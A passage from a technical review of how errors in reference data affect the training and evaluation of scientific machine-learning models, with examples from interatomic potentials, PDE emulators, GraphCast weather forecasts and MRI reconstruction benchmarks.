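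At each level, the researchers trained a model on 10,000 arrangements and tested it on the other 10,000, comparing its predictions with targets of the same level and of level 6. Level 6 is only a stand-in for the ground truth, because all six levels share the errors of the same approximation for how electrons interact. The model, qSNAP, is a linear regression on 4,186 features of the atoms' surroundings, so the algebra above applies to it directly. The training loss is the sum of the squared energy and force errors, with adjustable weights.

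These are the energy errors, in meV per atom, with the higher weight on energies:

| Level | Error of the targets | Model tested on its own level | Model tested on level 6 | Same, after removing a constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 118 | 473 | 164 |
| 2 | 64 | 33 | 54 | 32 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 6 | – | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

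And these are the force errors, in meV/Å, with the higher weight on forces:

| Level | Error of the targets | Model tested on its own level | Model tested on level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 418 | 379 | 243 |
| 2 | 163 | 191 | 117 |
| 3 | 78 | 132 | 109 |
| 4 | 51 | 118 | 107 |
| 5 | 10 | 107 | 107 |
| 6 | – | 107 | 107 |

When evaluated at level 1, the energy model trained at that level appears four times more accurate than it is, while the force model appears less accurate than it is. The force model's predictions are much more accurate than the forces it trained on.

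The figures are enough to estimate how much of the target error each model copied. If $B$ is the model's error against the best targets, $S$ its error against its own level and $T$ the error of the targets themselves, the copied share is

$$\frac{B^2+T^2-S^2}{2T^2}$$

This is 0.26 for the level 1 forces and 0.93 for the energies, which suggests that the model averaged out about three quarters of the force error and almost none of the energy error. The estimate assumes that the target errors in the test half are typical of the whole set.

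Energies and forces differ because of how the errors arise. With too few plane waves, the computed energy is always too high, and on average the level 1 energies are too high by about 445 meV per atom. Any model trained on them learns this offset. The error from a coarse k-point grid depends on the size and shape of the simulated cell, so it too is partly predictable. A force, however, is the slope of the energy as an atom moves within a fixed cell:

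$$F = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r}$$

A constant offset and any error that depends only on the cell disappear from the slope. The remaining force errors were roughly symmetric around zero. Each arrangement also supplies about 150 force components but only one energy, so the model has many more force errors to average over.

Giving forces more weight in training can therefore improve the predicted energies as well. With more weight on forces, the level 1 energy error after removing the offset fell from 164 to 105 meV per atom. By the same estimate, the copied share of the remaining energy error fell from 63% to 25%. With more weight on energies, the level 1 force error was 900 meV/Å instead of 243. When both kinds of target are available, it is better to give more weight to the one whose errors are closer to random.

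The model averages out some of the errors because it is smooth. As a cell gradually changes shape, the k-point grid changes in steps, and the computed energy can jump. The model cannot reproduce these jumps, so it partly recovers the smoother energies of the more precise calculations.

Simpler models are even less able to follow such features. A model with 105 features instead of 4,186 had similar errors against level 6 whether it was trained on level 3, 4 or 5, while the largest model clearly benefited from better targets. But the small model was less sensitive partly because it was less accurate. The versions that balanced energy accuracy against force accuracy were off by 30 to 40 meV per atom, so an additional error of 15 meV per atom in the targets made little difference.

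Baghishov and colleagues suggest making the targets about as precise as the model can be. Targets at precision level 5 gave the same accuracy as those at level 6 in a tenth of the computing time. For the same computing time, a smaller set of more precise calculations always did better than a larger set at level 1 or 2. More data can average out random errors, but using more precise targets may take less computing time.

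A larger model is not always more sensitive to noise. Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, used a simple formula for the forces between argon atoms, so they knew the ground truth exactly. They added Gaussian noise to the forces and energies of 250 arrangements of 64 atoms, trained three kinds of model on them, and tested the models on noise-free forces. Noise of up to 0.1 meV/Å had little effect. Above that, a model's error began to rise once the noise exceeded the error it already had on cleaner data.

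MACE, a graph neural network with by far the most parameters, had the smallest rise in error. Linear regression had the lowest error, followed by a small neural network. MACE's error rose least partly because it started out largest, and the same noise adds less to a larger error. If the errors are independent and their squares add, copied noise of size 1 raises an error of 1 to 1.41 but an error of 3 only to 3.16. Still, MACE showed little sign of overfitting despite its size, which surprised Sandberg and colleagues. The noise test covered only one simple material.

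### Emulators that beat their solver

In the beryllium experiment, models could be more accurate than their targets because some of the errors were too irregular to copy. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) shows that a network can also improve on targets whose errors are smooth and systematic. The paper studies emulators, which are networks that replace a numerical solver for equations of motion. The network learns from the solver to compute a system's state one time step ahead, and users then apply the network repeatedly to its own output.

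To compare the two, they use a more accurate reference solver $\tilde P$. If $f$ is the emulator, $P$ the solver that produced its training data and $u$ a starting state, the superiority ratio after $k$ steps is

$$\xi^{[k]} = \frac{E\big[\,d\big(f^k(u),\,\tilde P^k(u)\big)\big]}{E\big[\,d\big(P^k(u),\,\tilde P^k(u)\big)\big]}$$

where $d$ measures the error and the average runs over starting states. A ratio below 1 means that the emulator is more accurate than the solver it learned from.

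The simplest example is linear advection, in which a wave travels at constant speed without changing shape. The training solver, an implicit upwind scheme, is stable but wrongly damps the wave, and it damps short waves more than long ones. The emulator computes each new value from only two old ones:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = a\,u_i + b\,u_{i-1}$$

Suppose the wave moves half a grid cell per step and the training data contain only waves 100 cells long. The solver reduces the amplitude of these waves by 0.15% per step. Fitting the emulator to the solver's output gives $a=0.500$ and $b=0.499$, which reproduces the 0.15% loss exactly. For waves 20 cells long, which are absent from the training data, the emulator reduces the amplitude by 1.3% per step and the solver by 3.5%, a ratio of about 0.38.

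The emulator does better on the short waves because its simple form happens to damp them less than the solver does. It would lose this advantage if it learned from the solver's errors at short wavelengths. Koehler and Thuerey tested this by training on different mixtures of waves and always testing on a wave that fits five times into the domain. Adding shorter waves to the solver's training data made the emulator worse. The ratio rose from 0.57 with only the longest wave to 1.00 with the seven longest and 2.30 with the twenty longest.

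They then trained neural networks on the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. The training solver stopped after one round of an iterative calculation that should have continued until it converged, so its shocks moved incorrectly. The networks trained only on the early, smooth part of each simulation and then ran on into the shocks. These are the median superiority ratios from 30 training runs:

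| Architecture | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Dilated ResNet | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| UNet | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

After one step, all five networks were as inaccurate as the solver because they had copied its errors on the kind of state they trained on. The four networks designed for grid data then became more accurate than the solver, although two of them lost this advantage by step 10. The transformer, which had no built-in information about which points are neighbours, only got worse.

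A network can also be too flexible or not flexible enough. An advection test in which the wave moved three cells per step varied how many cells in each direction a convolutional network could use for each prediction. With a range of one cell, the ratio after 10 steps was 3.6, because the wave came from outside that range. The ratio was lowest, at 0.73, with a range of four cells. It rose to 0.82 with eleven, because the wider range gave the network more opportunity to learn the solver's errors.

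Whether an emulator beats its solver depends on the equation, the solver's errors, the architecture, the error measure and the number of steps. Koehler and Thuerey do not claim that emulators generally do, and their examples are all one-dimensional. The solver must also be fairly inaccurate. When they allowed the Burgers solver two rounds of iteration instead of one, the UNet's best ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97, and with three rounds the UNet never beat the solver. They cite a contrasting study by Mohan and colleagues, in which networks trained on simulations learned the numerical artifacts.

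Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, adds that the emulator's form must differ from the solver's. An emulator with the same form relearns the solver, including its errors. A tomography network has less room for this kind of improvement because it runs once per image, on readings similar to those it trained on, which corresponds to the first step in the table.

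### Late weather reports in Ethiopia

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on ERA5, provides a test on a real archive. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study the model's errors by comparing its six-hour forecasts for 2014 to 2016 with ERA5. On about 7% of dates, the 06:00 UTC forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 K colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km across.

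The fault turned out to be in ERA5. A cluster of Ethiopian weather stations often reports at 09:00 UTC instead of 06:00. ERA5's method for surface temperature accepts readings up to three hours early or late, so it compared the 09:00 readings with a forecast for 06:00, when the air is much cooler. It discards readings more than 7.5 °C from the forecast, so it usually rejected them. Sometimes the difference fell just within that limit, and the accepted readings made ERA5 too warm. Because the region has few stations, the error spread widely.

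Other evidence supports this explanation. The European Centre's short-range forecasts agreed with GraphCast on those days, and ERA5's temperatures higher in the atmosphere showed no such jumps. The dates also fell within GraphCast's training period, so the model had not reproduced errors in its own training data.

To see whether GraphCast had learned any of the error, the researchers removed the affected days and measured its average error at 06:00 on the rest. GraphCast was 0.14 K too warm over the region. This bias is warmer than in 98.8% of about 186,000 land areas of the same size, although cold biases this large are fairly common.

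The theory of squared error predicts a bias of about this size. GraphCast's input gave little indication of which days would be affected, so the output that minimized its squared error was the average target. The error affected between 0.5% and 8% of dates in the five periods sampled, from 1980 onwards. A typical error of 3 K on that share of days raises the average target by between 0.02 and 0.24 K. GraphCast probably learned this average, which gave it a small warm bias every day. The match is only rough, and other African regions have biases of similar size for other reasons.

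When the error was in GraphCast's 06:00 input map, its forecasts for 12:00 were 0.15 K too cold, compared with 0.045 K on other days. The difference of about 0.1 K is small next to the 3 K error in the starting temperature, so GraphCast had learned to filter out most of the false warmth.

Comparing a network with its training data can therefore reveal only those errors in the data that the network did not learn. If the late readings had passed the quality check every day, ERA5 would have been too warm every morning. GraphCast would have learned to forecast mornings that were too warm by the same amount, and the comparison would not have revealed the error.

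## Why low error on held-out reference data does not show that the output is correct

Researchers usually judge a network on held-out data, examples it did not train on. A low error there shows that the network has not merely memorized its training examples, but not that the targets are right, because the held-out targets contain the same kinds of error. How well the score measures accuracy depends on how large the target errors are and how far the network's output shares them.

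### What the reference error measures

With $y$ the ground truth, $t=y+e$ the target and $f$ the network's output, the gap between output and target is $f-t=(f-y)-e$. Squaring it and averaging over the held-out examples gives

$$E|f-t|^2 = E|f-y|^2 + E|e|^2 - 2E[(f-y)\cdot e]$$

The left side is the squared reference error, the only term that a test on held-out data measures. The right side contains the squared true error, the squared error of the targets, and a cross term that multiplies the network's error by the target's error pixel by pixel. The cross term is large when the network and the target tend to be wrong in the same places and in the same direction.

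If the network's errors are unrelated to the target's, the cross term averages to zero and the reference error is larger than the true error. If the network copies its targets exactly, then $f-y=e$, the terms cancel, and the reference error is 0 however bad the targets are. The copied share estimated earlier for the beryllium models is $E[(f-y)\cdot e]/E|e|^2$, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for an exact copy. The researchers could estimate it only because they had more precise targets to compare with. Without them, the true error, the target error and the cross term are three unknowns in one equation.

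Someone who knows roughly how accurate the reference is can still put limits on the true error. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big|\,\lVert e\rVert - \lVert f-t\rVert\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert f-y\rVert \;\le\; \lVert e\rVert + \lVert f-t\rVert$$

Suppose a network's output differs from the reference by 3% and the reference differs from the truth by 15%, both as percentages of the true image's norm. The output then differs from the truth by between 12% and 18%. The error is 12% if the output departs from the reference directly towards the truth, 18% if it departs directly away from the truth, and 15.3% if it departs at right angles to the reference's error.

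Suppose the reference has an error of 15%. If further training brings the network within 1% of the reference, the network's true error will lie between 14% and 16%. The closer match raises the lowest error the network could have, because it can be more accurate than the reference only by differing from it.

If the reference is 1% from the truth and the network is 3% from the reference, the network's true error is between 2% and 4%, so the held-out score is good evidence of its accuracy. The score is weak evidence when the reference's own error is larger than the network's difference from the reference.

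If the reference is within a distance $d$ of the truth, one network is certain to be more accurate than another only if its error against the reference is lower by more than $2d$. For a reference that is 15% off, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points, but the mean NRMSEs of the JET networks all lie within 5 points of each other.

### A better network with a worse score

The earlier single-reading example shows how a ranking can reverse. Let the truth $y$ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the input be $x=y+\varepsilon$, this time with a noise variance of 0.25. Network A trains on targets that carry the same noise as the input, so it learns to output $x$. Network B trains on second readings with independent noise of the same variance, so it learns the conditional mean, $x/1.25=0.8x$. Its mean squared error against $y$ is $0.2^2\times 1+0.8^2\times 0.25=0.20$.

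| Network | Score on targets sharing the input's noise | Score on targets with independent noise | True squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outputs $x$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B, outputs $0.8x$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

If each team reports the score on its own held-out data, network A gets a perfect 0 and network B gets 0.45, although B is more accurate. Testing both networks on A's data does not correct the ranking, because A still scores better.

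Testing both networks on targets with independent noise ranks them correctly. The noise adds its variance, 0.25, to every network's error, so the differences between networks do not change. This requires squared error and noise that averages to zero.

### Hidden noise in MRI

Tests of fast MRI often resemble the first column of scores. A scanner measures the spatial frequencies of the body's signal, known as k-space, and a complete scan takes minutes. To test a faster method, researchers usually take a complete scan, discard most of the measurements, reconstruct an image from the rest and compare it with the image from the complete scan. The measurements they kept, including their noise, contribute to both images.

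The noise is easy to overlook. Modern scanners receive the signal through several coils, and a common way to combine the coil images is to take the root of the sum of their squares (RSS). The noise in each coil averages to zero, but its square does not. With $C$ coils and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the signal's two components, a true combined brightness $a$ appears as roughly

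$$\sqrt{a^2+2C\sigma^2}$$

With 16 coils, a pixel with a true brightness of $10\sigma$ appears as about $11.5\sigma$, and empty air appears as about $5.7\sigma$ instead of 0. The remaining pixel-to-pixel fluctuations are no larger than $\sigma$, so the image looks cleaner than it is. *The Problem of Hidden Noise in MR Image Reconstruction* (Wang, An and Haldar, 2023) shows a brain scan in which the combined image looks almost free of noise, although the 16 coil images it was made from are plainly noisy.

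They tested whether this matters by scanning a brain five times. One scan served as the usual noisy reference, and the average of all five, with some further denoising, served as a better one. They then discarded two thirds of the data from the single scan and reconstructed the image with many strengths of regularization.

Scores against the noisy reference were negatively correlated with scores against the average of five passes, whether measured by squared error, absolute error or SSIM. This was true even though the average included the noisy pass, which should have pushed the two sets of scores towards agreement. Tuning the regularization on the noisy reference would have made the image worse, and the setting chosen that way did produce a blurrier image.

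In a second experiment, this time with neural networks, Wang and colleagues denoised 3,400 brain slices to create clean references, added realistic noise back, and trained 24 versions of one network on the noisy data. The versions differed in loss function, training time and depth. Scores against the noisy references poorly predicted scores against the clean ones, and the version that scored best against the noisy references was not the one that scored best against the clean ones. The denoised slices only approximate the truth, but the researchers knew exactly what noise they had added.

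Their remedy is to ask how probable the reference image would be if the reconstruction were correct. RSS brightness follows a known distribution, the noncentral chi distribution. For a pixel with brightness $f$ in the reconstruction and $t$ in the reference, its negative log-likelihood is

$$\frac{f^2}{2\sigma^2} + (C-1)\log f - \log I_{C-1}\!\left(\frac{ft}{\sigma^2}\right) + \text{const}$$

where $I_{C-1}$ is a modified Bessel function and the constant does not depend on $f$. The metric adds this up over the image, and lower is better. For a reference pixel of $11.5\sigma$ with 16 coils, the lowest value is at about $f=10\sigma$, which is the true brightness in the example above. A squared-error score would be best at $11.5\sigma$. In both experiments the new metric agreed closely with the scores against the better reference.

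This corrects the brightness for noise but does not fully solve the problem of shared noise, because an output that followed the reference's noise pixel by pixel, at the corrected brightness, would still get the best score. The journal version, *The "hidden noise" problem in MR image reconstruction* (2024), reports only that noise-aware metrics reduced the problem.

Noise matters more on portable scanners with weak magnets. In *Accelerating Low-field MRI*, Shimron, Shan and colleagues (2024) scanned a head-shaped phantom at 6.5 millitesla, a few hundred times weaker than a hospital scanner. They made one reference from 16 repetitions and another from 256, which should have about a quarter of the noise. Then they discarded half of the 16-repetition data and reconstructed the image from the other half with several methods.

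A plain Fourier transform with zeros in place of the missing data scored better against the 16-repetition reference than an "unrolled" neural network, which alternates learned corrections with checks against the measurements. The network scored better against the 256-repetition reference, and its image was visibly sharper. The Fourier transform left the noise as it was, so its output matched the noise in the 16-repetition reference, which was made from the same data. The network scored worse against that reference because it removed noise.

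Another network, based on transformers, ranked first against both the noisier reference and the better one. The better reference was a 256-repetition scan that took nearly two hours. Few patients could lie still that long, so most tests on people have to use the noisier kind. When the researchers scanned a volunteer's brain on the same machine, the plain Fourier transform had the best SSIM of all the methods, despite visible noise and artifacts in its images.

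### Adding noise back to win a competition

When a competition scores entries against a noisy reference, teams have an incentive to match the noise too. fastMRI is a public collection of raw MRI data from New York University, and its organizers have run competitions in which teams reconstruct images from incomplete scans. The organizers ranked entries by their structural similarity (SSIM) to root-sum-of-squares (RSS) images, then showed the highest-ranked ones to radiologists.

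Schlemper, Qin and colleagues (2019), a team led from Imperial College London, used networks that combined the coils in a way that left less noise bias than RSS. The networks' outputs therefore differed from the RSS references, especially in scans with little signal. The team trained an extra network, solely for the competition, to make their images look like RSS images. They write in *Σ-net* that this step "has no practical relevance and visually decreases the quality" of their results.

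The *Σ-net* team also tried fine-tuning a network on each patient's raw measurements, which gave the sharpest and most natural-looking images. At eightfold acceleration, these images had a mean SSIM of 0.881, compared with 0.892 for the smoother images from the combination of networks that the team entered. In a longer paper also titled *Σ-net* (2019), the team switched to references with less noise bias to compare methods more fairly.

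The 2020 competition kept the RSS references because the organizers could not agree on a replacement. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, acknowledge that the scoring treated the noise in these references as ground truth. One team, HungryGrads, set the air around the head to almost exactly zero, the correct value. This lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, to between 0.4 and 0.5, while the leaders scored above 0.95.

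The SSIM formula explains the size of the penalty. Where the output is zero, its mean, its variance and its covariance with the reference all vanish, which leaves

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1}{\mu_t^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2}{\sigma_t^2+C_2}$$

The constants are small, so even faint background noise in the reference brings this value close to 0. Air fills much of each image, so these low values lower the average.

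The rankings were still informative, because the noisy reference was adequate for separating entries that were far apart, as the bounds would suggest. When Muckley and colleagues recalculated the scores without the background, only one finalist place changed, and HungryGrads would still have missed the final. Among the finalists, the entry with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists in 16 of 18 cases. One team was clearly ahead on every measure. The next two differed only in the third decimal place of SSIM at both accelerations, and the radiologists ranked them in the opposite order.

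### Processing that makes the test easier

Reference images can also differ from the truth because software altered them before their release. Public databases often hold finished MRI images without the raw measurements. Researchers who need raw data for training can convert an image back into spatial frequencies, discard most of them and treat the rest as raw data from a fast scan. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) shows that this practice can make a method look much better than it is.

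The first cause studied is zero-padding. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured frequencies with zeros before converting them. When a researcher later converts the image back to frequencies, the real data occupy only the centre of a larger grid. Simulated fast scans usually sample the centre most densely, so they keep a larger share of the real data than the researcher intended. With the grid doubled in each direction, a scan that nominally kept 17% of the data kept between 24% and 38% of the real measurements, so a reported sixfold acceleration was actually between 2.6-fold and 4.1-fold.

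The second is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. The method no longer has to reconstruct detail that is missing from both the input and the reference.

To isolate these effects, Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways, then tuned, trained and tested three methods separately on each version. The methods were compressed sensing, which looks for an image that can be made from a few wavelets; dictionary learning, which builds the image from small learned patches; and a neural network. The table shows how far NRMSE fell when only the processing changed. The ranges cover different sampling patterns and accelerations.

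| Method | Fall in NRMSE with doubled grid | Fall in NRMSE with heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 26–34% | 39–67% |
| Dictionary learning | 37–42% | 15–36% |
| Neural network | 38–41% | 36–44% |

The preprint *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) reports an artificial improvement of 25% to 48% in some cases. With JPEG compression, the scores improved as the images got visibly worse. At the default compression level, the network's images looked the same as they did without compression, but its NRMSE was 30% lower.

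The improvement disappears in real use, where the data come straight from a scanner. Networks trained on zero-padded data performed up to 47% worse on unpadded versions of the same test images, and some fine detail near the meniscus, a common site of knee injuries, was barely visible.

Some researchers defend using processed data because they only want to find the best of several methods. Shimron and colleagues accept that this is sometimes reasonable, and all three methods they tested did benefit from the processing. But papers also report absolute figures, such as a tenfold acceleration, and other researchers compare their own results with those figures. A careful team using raw data could then struggle to publish because its uninflated results look uncompetitive.

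### References that the scanner partly filled in

Even raw data may include values that were calculated rather than measured. Because each coil receives the signal most strongly from nearby tissue, a scanner can skip some measurements and calculate them from the others, a technique called parallel imaging. Some public datasets contain k-space completed this way. In *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis*, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2024) tested what happens when researchers treat this k-space as fully measured.

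Researchers started with complete data, discarded some of it and filled the gaps with a standard parallel-imaging method. They then treated the filled-in scan as complete and used it to test the same method again. On a phantom, on a real brain scan and on slices from 300 fastMRI subjects, the measured error was lower than with truly complete data. When they discarded the same data both times, the error was zero.

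In *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (2026), the same researchers derive why. Let $P$ be the points that the scanner measured, $Q$ the points that the tester keeps and $\Omega$ the full grid. Linear parallel imaging fills in each missing point as a weighted sum of known ones, so write $W(P,Q)$ for the weights that carry values from $P$ to $Q$. If $m$ holds the measured values, the error that the test reports is

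$$\Delta W^{T}m,\qquad \Delta W = W(P,Q)\,W(Q,\Omega) - W(P,\Omega)$$

This is the difference between filling the grid by way of $Q$ and filling it directly. The formula does not include the values that the scanner skipped, so the test cannot measure the error in the filled-in points. If $Q=P$, the first step changes nothing, so the two results are identical and the reported error is zero, apart from small effects of regularization.

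Frenklak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the reported error at each point of k-space. The limit is the overall signal strength multiplied by a factor that depends only on the coils and the two sampling patterns, so anyone who knows these can work out in advance where a test will be too easy. On a small simulated phantom, the limit predicted where the errors appeared. For a scan filled in at twofold acceleration and tested at threefold, the limit was only slightly lower than for a complete scan, so the bias is not always large. The theory covers linear methods and does not yet extend to neural networks.

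The JET archive resembles the extreme case $Q=P$, because its images are computed from the same bolometer readings that the network receives. Apart from the effect of the algorithm's extra settings, a network could reach a reference error of zero, and that would give no information about what the bolometers missed.

### An erased lesion

An average over a whole image can hide a serious error even when the reference is perfect. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* includes a calculation for a network that erases a small lesion. Let $v$ be the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and let $r$ be the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by that elsewhere. The overall error is a weighted average:

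$$\mathrm{MSE} = v\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{lesion}} + (1-v)\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{elsewhere}} = \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{elsewhere}}\,\big(1+v(r-1)\big)$$

If the error had been the same everywhere before, erasing the lesion multiplies it by the last factor. PSNR is logarithmic, so it falls by

$$10\log_{10}\big(1+v(r-1)\big)\ \text{dB}$$

A small stroke of 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, fills less than a ten-thousandth of a brain of 1.2 to 1.6 litres. If the typical error inside the stroke is ten times that elsewhere, then $r=100$ and PSNR falls by about 0.03 dB. With the same $r$, PSNR falls by about 0.15 dB for a stroke of five times the volume and by less than 0.002 dB for a 5 mm³ bleed.

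The calculation assumes a uniform error elsewhere and a chosen value of $r$, so it shows that such an error could go unnoticed, but not how often this happens. The conclusion does not depend much on $r$, though, because $r$ would have to be several thousand for the 100 mm³ stroke to worsen the score by even 1 dB.

Images in fusion are smaller, so a local error changes the metrics more. If a JET network erased a bright spot of 25 pixels out of 22,540, again with $r=100$, PSNR would fall by 0.45 dB and an NRMSE of 0.033 would rise to 0.035. The change is measurable, but anyone reading the average would be unlikely to suspect a missing feature.

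Such errors occurred in the 2020 fastMRI entries, even in images with high SSIM scores. Radiologists found false vessels and a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and in some cases a network had turned an abnormality into something resembling normal anatomy. There is little evidence on how well scores predict diagnostic quality, since only 18 of the 263 studies in the brain-MRI review recorded both a pixel-based score and a reader's assessment on the same data.

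An imperfect reference makes this worse. If the reference method had already erased the lesion, a network that restored it would score slightly lower than one that left it out.

### Fidelity and correctness

Chemists have a good argument for testing a network on exactly the kind of target it trained on. Rosen, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator*, tested five models that predict energies and forces for atoms of almost any element. They chose 100 structures covering 82 elements and compared the predictions with two sets of DFT energies. One set came with the structures. They computed the other themselves, using the same DFT settings as each model's training data. These are the mean absolute errors in meV per atom:

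| Model | Against the supplied energies | Against energies with matching settings |
|---|---|---|
| TensorNet-MatPES | 260.8 | 50.4 |
| MACE-MatPES | 261.7 | 49.7 |
| MACE-OMat | 70.1 | 31.2 |
| UMA-OMat | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| PET-OMat | 69.4 | 19.8 |

The two MatPES models look five times worse on the supplied energies, partly because their training data left out the Hubbard *U*, a correction that DFT users apply to some materials. By the triangle inequality, the two sets of DFT energies for the TensorNet model must differ by at least 210 meV per atom on average. Rosen and colleagues conclude that a meaningful benchmark needs matching settings, because otherwise differences between DFT calculations are counted as model error. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) contains the same recommendation for quantitative comparisons.

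Error on held-out reference data measures fidelity, which is how closely a network reproduces its reference. Anyone replacing a slow algorithm with a fast network needs to know this, as does anyone deciding whether to train longer or collect more data. Fidelity was also the stated aim at JET in 2017. It can only be measured against targets from the same reference method used in training, because any other target mixes the network's mistakes with disagreements between references.

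Correctness is how closely the output matches reality, and the column of matching energies measures that no better than the other column. An error of 19.8 meV per atom is the distance from one DFT calculation, regardless of how far that calculation is from reality. Rosen and colleagues describe low errors on energies and forces as a prerequisite for useful simulations, but add that these do not guarantee that the simulations are accurate.

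Treating low reference error as correctness can distort model rankings. A model can have a lower error simply because its training data used the same energy conventions for each element as the test data, as *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) points out. The study therefore tests models on a DFT database that none of them trained on. This brings back the mismatch that Rosen and colleagues warn about, so the study also measures how much careful DFT calculations disagree with each other and compares the models' errors with that disagreement. Once a model's reference error is smaller than the disagreement, reducing it further is poor evidence of greater accuracy.

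Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) write in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* that in sophisticated simulations, general-purpose models often differ less from their reference calculations than those calculations differ from experiment. In such cases, better training data matter as much as better models. Most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty predict its error relative to the DFT reference. *Errors that matter* (2026) instead combines several DFT approximations, calibrated on experiments, to estimate the error relative to reality.

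## How to measure errors when no perfect ground truth exists

Without ground truth, no single test measures the whole error of a reconstruction, but several tests each measure part of it. It makes sense to test the reference method before the network, because faulty targets need correcting even if the network reproduces them well. The easiest checks use only data already in the archive.

### Tracing and checking the targets

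The first step is to find out how each target was produced, including the software version, the settings and any later processing. This is often hard in MRI. *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook* (Tamir, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2025) lists interpolation, filtering and brightness correction among the steps that scanner makers often keep secret. Researchers can therefore receive processed images without knowing it, which is one way the zero-padded images described earlier end up in tests.

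Published descriptions can also leave out settings that matter. Tamir and colleagues describe a 2020 challenge in which research groups tried to reproduce a published method for measuring T1, a magnetic property of tissue. Results varied twice as much between groups as within them, even though the groups used standard phantoms under strictly controlled conditions. An archive that combines sites or years may contain similar differences.

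A target's history shows where errors might come from but not how large they are. For that, it helps to find a law that the true values must obey. The forces on the atoms of an isolated molecule, for example, must add up to zero, because moving the whole molecule sideways does not change its energy. If each computed force is the true force $F_i$ plus an error $e_i$, then

$$\sum_i (F_i + e_i) = \sum_i e_i$$

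The sum of the computed forces, called the net force, therefore equals the sum of the errors, and anyone can calculate it without knowing the true forces.

Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, checked the net forces in seven DFT datasets that chemists use to train networks. They treated a net force above 1 meV/Å per atom as a sign of significant errors. For four of the datasets, they also recomputed the forces in 1,000 randomly chosen structures, using stricter numerical settings but the same DFT approximation.

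| Dataset | Structures with net force below the threshold | Typical (RMS) error of a force component, meV/Å |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, larger basis set | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.7 |

General-purpose models now reach force errors as low as 10 meV/Å, so the errors in ANI-1x are larger than the model errors researchers want to measure with it. In Transition1x, a few outliers caused most of the error, and removing them lowers it to 4.0 meV/Å.

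The ANI-1x figures come from the part of the dataset calculated with a larger basis set, which describes the electrons in more detail and should give better forces. The part with the smaller basis set had negligible net forces. Kuryla and colleagues traced the large net forces in three of the datasets to a time-saving approximation in older versions of the program ORCA. They found a different fault in part of OMAT24, the materials dataset behind the OMat models. In that part, 65% of structures exceeded the threshold because the calculations had stopped too early.

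Checking the net force misses errors that cancel. If a calculation makes a bond too stiff, the errors on its two atoms are equal and opposite, and the net force is still zero. Many structures with net forces below the threshold had individual errors above 1 meV/Å. The newer version of ORCA produces almost no net force, but the same approximation still changes some individual forces by several meV/Å. Recomputing the forces reveals these errors, but not errors from the DFT approximation, which both calculations share. A small net force is therefore only weak evidence that a target is right, although a large one is good evidence of an error.

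### Repeats and small perturbations

Repeated measurements of the same object show how much noise affects a reconstruction. If the noise in two repeats is independent and equally strong, everything else cancels when we subtract one result from the other:

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(\hat z_1 - \hat z_2)^2\big]$$

Repeating a measurement exposes only the error that changes from one repeat to the next. Suppose the true value of a pixel is 10 and two repeats give 12.9 and 13.1. Their sample standard deviation puts the noise at about 0.14, but both values are wrong by about 3.

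Real repeats are often impossible because patients move and plasmas change. A researcher can instead add simulated noise to one set of measurements many times and reconstruct each copy. Kleineisel, Lauer and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of resolution and noise in magnetic resonance images*, did this with two brain images of one patient. They first recorded the scanner's noise with no signal present, then used its strength and its correlation between coils to make 1,000 noisy copies. For each pixel, they computed

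$$g = \frac{\sigma_{\text{fast}}}{\sigma_{\text{full}}\sqrt{R}}$$

where the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations across copies for the shortened and the complete scan, and $R$ is the acceleration, here 4. A scan with a quarter of the data should have twice the noise, so a $g$ above 1 means that the reconstruction method amplifies noise further. GRAPPA, a standard parallel-imaging method, did so. Compressed sensing and two neural networks suppressed noise in most of the image.

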